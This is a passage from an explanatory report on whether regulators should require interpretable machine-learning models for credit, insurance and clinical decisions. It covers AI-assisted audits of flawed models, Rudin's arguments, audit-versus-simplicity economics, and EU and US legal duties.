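| Kind of model | Audits of flawed copies that found the flaw | Average number of problems reported per audit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
| EBM | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |
| Boosted trees | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |

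The audits missed only one flaw, the weakest of the reversed risk factors, and missed it all three times. When an audit found a flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. A short program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three types of flaw found all 24.

False alarms were much more common than misses. Of the 1,089 reports Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those described something real but too small to count, such as a minor step in a curve. The EBMs and boosted trees received the most reports because their predictions consist of steps. But 15% of all checked reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Of the 24 audits of clean models, 21 reported at least one problem, and in 11 the first problem listed was not in the model. A hospital would therefore have to verify each report, which it can do by querying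 the model again.

The audits found the flaws in neural networks as reliably as those in EBMs, which weakens the argument that people need a readable model to find its errors. But the planted flaws were large, and the prompt named the three types to look for. The test included no reader who could see the EBMs' curves, so it doesn't show whether seeing them would have reduced the false alarms.

Errors like the asthma term pose a further difficulty because they come from true patterns in the data. Liu and Yang also had GPT-6 Astra list unexpected relationships in the clean models. Only 11% of these held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships, so most of the surprises were probably noise. Checking against later patients is a good way to remove noise, but the asthma pattern would pass that check as long as hospitals kept sending asthmatics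 to intensive care. To recognise the pattern as dangerous, the reader has to know how hospitals treat asthmatics and what the hospital will use the prediction for.

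## Whether to require interpretable models, and for which systems

A regulator could require lenders, hospitals and courts to use interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explanations of opaque models can be unfaithful and that an interpretable model is often just as accurate on structured data.

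### Rudin's case for a requirement

A post hoc explanation can't match an opaque model in every case. If it did, people could use the explanation to make predictions and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader usually can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still attribute them to the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history. The race term could therefore have captured nonlinear effects of those two features, and COMPAS may not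 use race at all.

Rudin argues that complex and simple models usually perform about equally well when the columns are meaningful and analysts have prepared the data carefully. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

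A short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If staff enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of the forms contain at least one. And a judge who can read the rules knows which factors they leave out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many may not know they need to.

COMPAS is opaque because its formula is secret, and its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. People who want to check decisions based on such models need the models to be both interpretable and public. A rule that only required interpretability would let a company keep its formula secret, and a rule that only required publication would let it release a million network weights that nobody can follow.

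The argument about faithfulness supports models that people can read as a whole more than models they can read only one case at a time. In LocalGLMnet and TICL³, the weighted sum is the prediction, so it can't differ from the model's output. But it doesn't show how the model computed the weights, and several different sums can produce the same score. A rule that only required exact explanations would allow both models.

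Rudin makes two proposals. The stricter would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The milder would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

### Objections about accuracy, testing and definitions

A ban on opaque models could lead to avoidable deaths or financial losses where those models are more accurate. In the pneumonia project, the researchers chose a logistic regression over a more accurate neural network, and the regression would have ranked more of the high-risk patients too low. The best tuned networks still beat GA2Ms on most full-size datasets. Rudin's stricter proposal largely avoids this problem because it applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

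A rule that requires interpretable models where they perform "equally well" needs to specify a margin. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 10.0% of cases and an interpretable one in 10.2%, and exactly one of them is right in 4% of cases. With 1,000 test cases, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points, too large to show which model is more accurate. With a million cases, the standard error is 0.02 points, and a company could show that its opaque model is better and claim an exemption. The regulator would have to decide whether to accept two extra mistakes in every 1,000 decisions in exchange for a model that people can check, which depends on how serious the mistakes are.

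A company that wants to sell an opaque model also has little reason to search hard for an interpretable alternative. Comparisons can be poor even without that motive, as when Kadra and colleagues tested a badly fitted neural additive model. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage careless comparisons, but outsiders can criticise a comparison only if they can repeat it. A regulator could instead name a standard program, such as the EBM, and have someone independent run it on the company's data. This would cost little, because an EBM is quick to fit.

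Some critics reply that testing a model can replace reading it. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) argued that even an opaque algorithm can be acceptable if its operator can verify that it works as intended and can find and correct harmful results. According to the Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, people can check an outcome without understanding the neural network that produced it, but highly consequential decisions call for more explainability.

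The evidence partly supports this reply. GPT-6 Astra found planted flaws in neural networks just by querying them, while people who could see a model's formula or curves often missed its errors. But a test finds only what somebody thought to test for, and an accuracy test can't reveal an error that is also in the test data, such as the asthma error in the pneumonia models. Lenders have a similar problem because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The two methods work best together, because reading a curve can raise a suspicion that a test can then confirm.

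"Interpretable" is also hard to define in a rule. Rudin concedes that the word has no all-purpose definition, because what people can use differs between fields. For structured data, Rudin often favors sparsity, arguing that people can handle only about seven things at once. By that standard, Caruana and colleagues' hospital readmission model with 4,456 terms is not interpretable, although each term is an ordinary curve or heatmap. Richman and Wüthrich call LocalGLMnet fully transparent, although nobody can survey its coefficients. If a rule left the definition vague, a company could choose the one that suits its product.

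A regulator could specify what a reader must be able to do with a model instead of requiring that it be "interpretable". For example, the reader might have to be able to calculate a new case's score from published curves and work out how the score changes when one feature changes. People can do both with a small GAM or a VCM with a few named effect modifiers, but with LocalGLMnet they have to run the network to do either.

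Even a precise definition involves a judgment about how much accuracy a shorter model is worth. The algorithm behind the three-rule list makes this explicit by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If a model-fitting method applies a penalty of λ = 0.01 for each rule, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. An analyst can choose λ for each problem, but a legal limit on the number of terms would impose the same tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy on a parole decision and a phone contract.

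### Simple models or audits of complex ones

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare limiting a model's complexity with auditing it. In their setup, a lender wants the most accurate predictions, while a regulator has somewhat different goals. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model and sees only an "explainer", a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few features.

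Under the first policy, the lender may use only a linear model of a few features, and the regulator controls that model completely. Under the second, the lender may use any model whose explainer has the coefficients the regulator sets. The lender matches those coefficients but does what it likes with any part of the model's behavior that the explainer does not capture.

Let f be the lender's preferred prediction function and f_R the regulator's. With squared error, the audit is better for the regulator if

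min over β of E[(f(x) − f_R(x) − β·x_S)²] < min over β of E[(f_R(x) − β·x_T)²]

Here x_S contains the explainer's features and x_T those of the simple model. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the explainer can't capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model can't capture. Limiting the lender to simple models is therefore better only if the regulator's ideal model is close to a simple one, or if the disagreement is large and hard to describe with a few features.

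Suppose there are four equally large groups of applicants, and the regulator can follow only one feature. The lender treats a home-equity credit line as a good sign, but the regulator treats it as a bad one, fearing that such borrowers will default in a recession. The table gives the predicted chance of repayment in percent.

| Applicant | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Simple model of past defaults | Audit of past defaults | Audit of credit lines |
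|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past default, no credit line | 85 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| No past default, credit line | 85 | 75 | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| Past default, no credit line | 55 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Past default, credit line | 75 | 65 | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| Mean squared distance from the regulator's ideal | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Past defaults explain more of the lender's scores than credit lines do, so a general-purpose explainer would show past defaults. But auditing that feature changes nothing, because the lender and the regulator already agree that the average score should be 85 without a past default and 65 with one. The regulator would do better to impose the simple model than to audit past defaults. Auditing credit lines removes the whole disagreement by making the lender add 10 points for applicants without a credit line and subtract 10 for those with one. Blattner and colleagues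 prove more generally that the best explainer targets the disagreement between the two sides rather than the model's average behavior.

If the two sides disagree only about which groups of people matter most, the regulator needs neither policy. Given enough data, a flexible model can predict accurately for every group at once, while a simple model has to give up accuracy for one group to improve it for another.

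Blattner and colleagues then tested the policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Boosted trees used 518 variables to predict whether each person would go two years without a default. The simple models were linear regressions on five variables, and the explainers also used five. In the first test, the regulator wanted a smaller difference between the scores of minority borrowers and others. The table gives the approval gap for a lender that approves everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%.

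| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex, general-purpose audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.103 |

The targeted audit closed the gap in approvals and still gave more accurate predictions than either simple model.

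In the second test, the regulator cared only about a recession in which 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default. The error in that recession was 0.156 for the complex model with a targeted audit and 0.175 for the regulator's preferred simple model. The lender gave the recession a weight of 20%, and by its measure the audited model also had a lower error than the regulator's simple model, 0.131 against 0.142. But a simple model of the lender's own choice would have had an error of 0.123. Audits therefore don't benefit both sides in every comparison, although Blattner and colleagues describe the gain from complex models as an improvement for both.

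Limits on model complexity also affect who gets a loan. In good times, the lender approved 534 of every 1,000 applicants who would default when it used a complex model without an audit, and 632 when it used a simple model. With the simple model, it also approved slightly fewer of those who would repay, 882 per 1,000 instead of 897.

These results are strong evidence against limiting lenders to five-variable linear models, but Rudin does not propose such a strict limit. Blattner and colleagues did not test a GAM or an EBM, which could have used all 518 variables and might have come much closer to the boosted trees. A GAM would also let the regulator inspect every curve, including those for variables that the five-variable explainer leaves out, though reading 518 curves would be a lot of work.

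The audit also requires a regulator that can work out which coefficients to demand. The regulator in the test did this by first fitting its own boosted trees to the same data, but many real regulators lack the data or the staff to do so. The setup assumes that the lender only wants accurate predictions. A real lender might look for ways to pass the audit without changing its decisions much.

### Duties in European law

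As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act does not require interpretable models. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include models that use tabular data to score people's creditworthiness, select job applicants, or price life and health insurance, but not those that price car insurance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. Models already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an existing opaque credit model for years.

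Article 13, one of the postponed duties, requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also requires information on the system's accuracy and limitations. Alongside that information, a linear rule for each case would probably help to meet the transparency requirement, and a good post hoc explanation might too.

Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and override it. The article mentions "interpretation tools", which suggests that lawmakers expected some systems to be opaque. A per-case rule helps a supervisor interpret an output but shows little about the system's limitations. To learn those, the supervisor needs tests or a model that can be read as a whole. The article also requires supervisors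 to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's formula did not help people correct its mistakes.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, only one technical standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows such standards, so those still being drafted could determine in practice how readable a model has to be.

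Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the decision's main elements and of a high-risk system's role in it. The 2026 amendments did not change this article, which still applies from August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify credit models and similar systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. A per-case rule could supply the main elements of a decision if its contributions are meaningful, but it would not show the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could have overruled the system.

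The EU's data protection law has separate duties for fully automated decisions. Rudin complained that it left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

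A per-case linear rule would need a plain-language explanation. Its coefficients could also give the wrong result for different data, so the company would have to rerun the model, as it would with an opaque one.

### Duties in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected loan applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and its official commentary adds that these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts a simple method: the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants and lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it.

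With a GAM, a lender can read the points from the curves. A per-case linear rule also gives points for every feature, so it seems to comply, but the reasons it gives may be arbitrary. In the lending example with four equivalent VCMs, the applicant's notice would depend on which one the software happened to learn.

A notice based on TICL³'s coefficients could also omit a factor the lender had considered, because a feature with a coefficient of zero can still influence the prediction.

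In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, that covered how banks check their models. It called for "effective challenge" by informed people who could be objective about the model. They were to examine whether its design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. The guidance did not prohibit any type of model. Supervisors can revise such guidance without new legislation, so it can change faster than the law on credit notices.

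A per-case rule would add little to such a review. The reviewers have to judge the whole model, including how it will treat future applicants, so they would have to test the network behind the coefficients like any other opaque model. With a GAM or a VCM with a few effect modifiers, they could check the design directly.

Insurance comes closest to requiring readable models in practice. State laws generally prohibit car and home insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and insurers usually have to file their rates with the state. A traditional filing contains tables of rating factors from which a regulator can calculate the premium for any driver. A GLM with a log link converts into such tables because each weight becomes a multiplier. A weight of 0.18 for young drivers raises their premium by about 20%. A GAM converts in the same way, and a coefficient with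 one effect modifier becomes a two-way table.

A model that sets new coefficients for every driver does not fit this format, because the regulator would need the whole network to calculate a premium. This is a practical obstacle rather than a general ban. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the state regulators, first wrote its guide to reviewing pricing models for GLMs and later added checklists for other types, including tree-based ones.

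### Systems that do not work on tables

Rudin argues that people can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Lobet and Chiaromonte attempt this with varying-coefficient models that have one coefficient per pixel. On artificial pictures, all versions with a suitable network located the objects better than Grad-CAM, a standard post hoc method. But after the researchers tuned a cut-off for each method, their models needed extra techniques, such as averaging several models, to match Grad-CAM.

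The coefficients show which parts of the image led the network to predict a triangle, but not why they did, because the network that combines neighbouring pixels is still opaque.

Another approach, used in self-explaining networks, is to build the weighted sum from concepts that the network learns. Lobet and Chiaromonte criticise this because it leaves the reader with two opaque parts, one that produces the concepts and one that produces the coefficients.

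XNNTab, the network of Elhadri and colleagues, shows that learned concepts are hard to interpret even on tabular data. Its coefficients are fixed, so only the concepts are opaque. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, turns the first network's internal values into a longer list in which relatively few entries are active at once. A separate program then searches for a short rule describing the rows that activate each entry most strongly.

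The prediction is exactly a weighted sum of the entries, but the rules describe the entries only roughly. In the income data, one entry responded strongly to 15,294 people, and its rule (unmarried, less educated, no large capital gains) covered 76% of them. Another entry's rule covered only 24%. Predictions used an average of 29 entries for the income data and 115 for a forest cover dataset. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but they acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and that some entries have none.

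*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that was also built to be readable. It stores several fixed lists of numbers for each word, roughly corresponding to the word's senses, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these lists. A transformer computes the weights from the whole text. People can inspect and edit the lists, but the function that sets the weights is opaque, as in LocalGLMnet. The model had 170 million parameters and performed about as well as an ordinary one with 124 million, and both are tiny by current standards.

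People who want to understand today's large language models have to study them after training. In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious approach, researchers try to trace how a network's internal parts produce its output. Seet and colleagues consider such full understanding ideal, but they find the weaker goal of reliably changing a model's behavior without knowing how it works more attainable. In activation steering, for example, people change the behavior by adding numbers to the model's internal state while it runs.

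Interpretable models' success on tabular data doesn't carry over to images and text because a table comes with features that people already understand. Doctors agreed on what age and creatinine mean before anyone fitted a model to them. A network for images or text has to learn its own features, and people can only infer what those mean from examples. Seet and colleagues describe a further obstacle, superposition, in which networks tend to represent more features than they have units, so one unit takes part in several unrelated features and no single unit has a clear meaning.

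Making the last step a weighted sum does not make a model interpretable, since ordinary neural networks already end with a weighted sum of learned features. A regulator could reasonably require interpretable models for some credit scores, insurance prices and clinical risk scores. No interpretable model yet matches the ability of a chatbot, so a regulator has to oversee chatbots through testing, monitoring and partial explanations.
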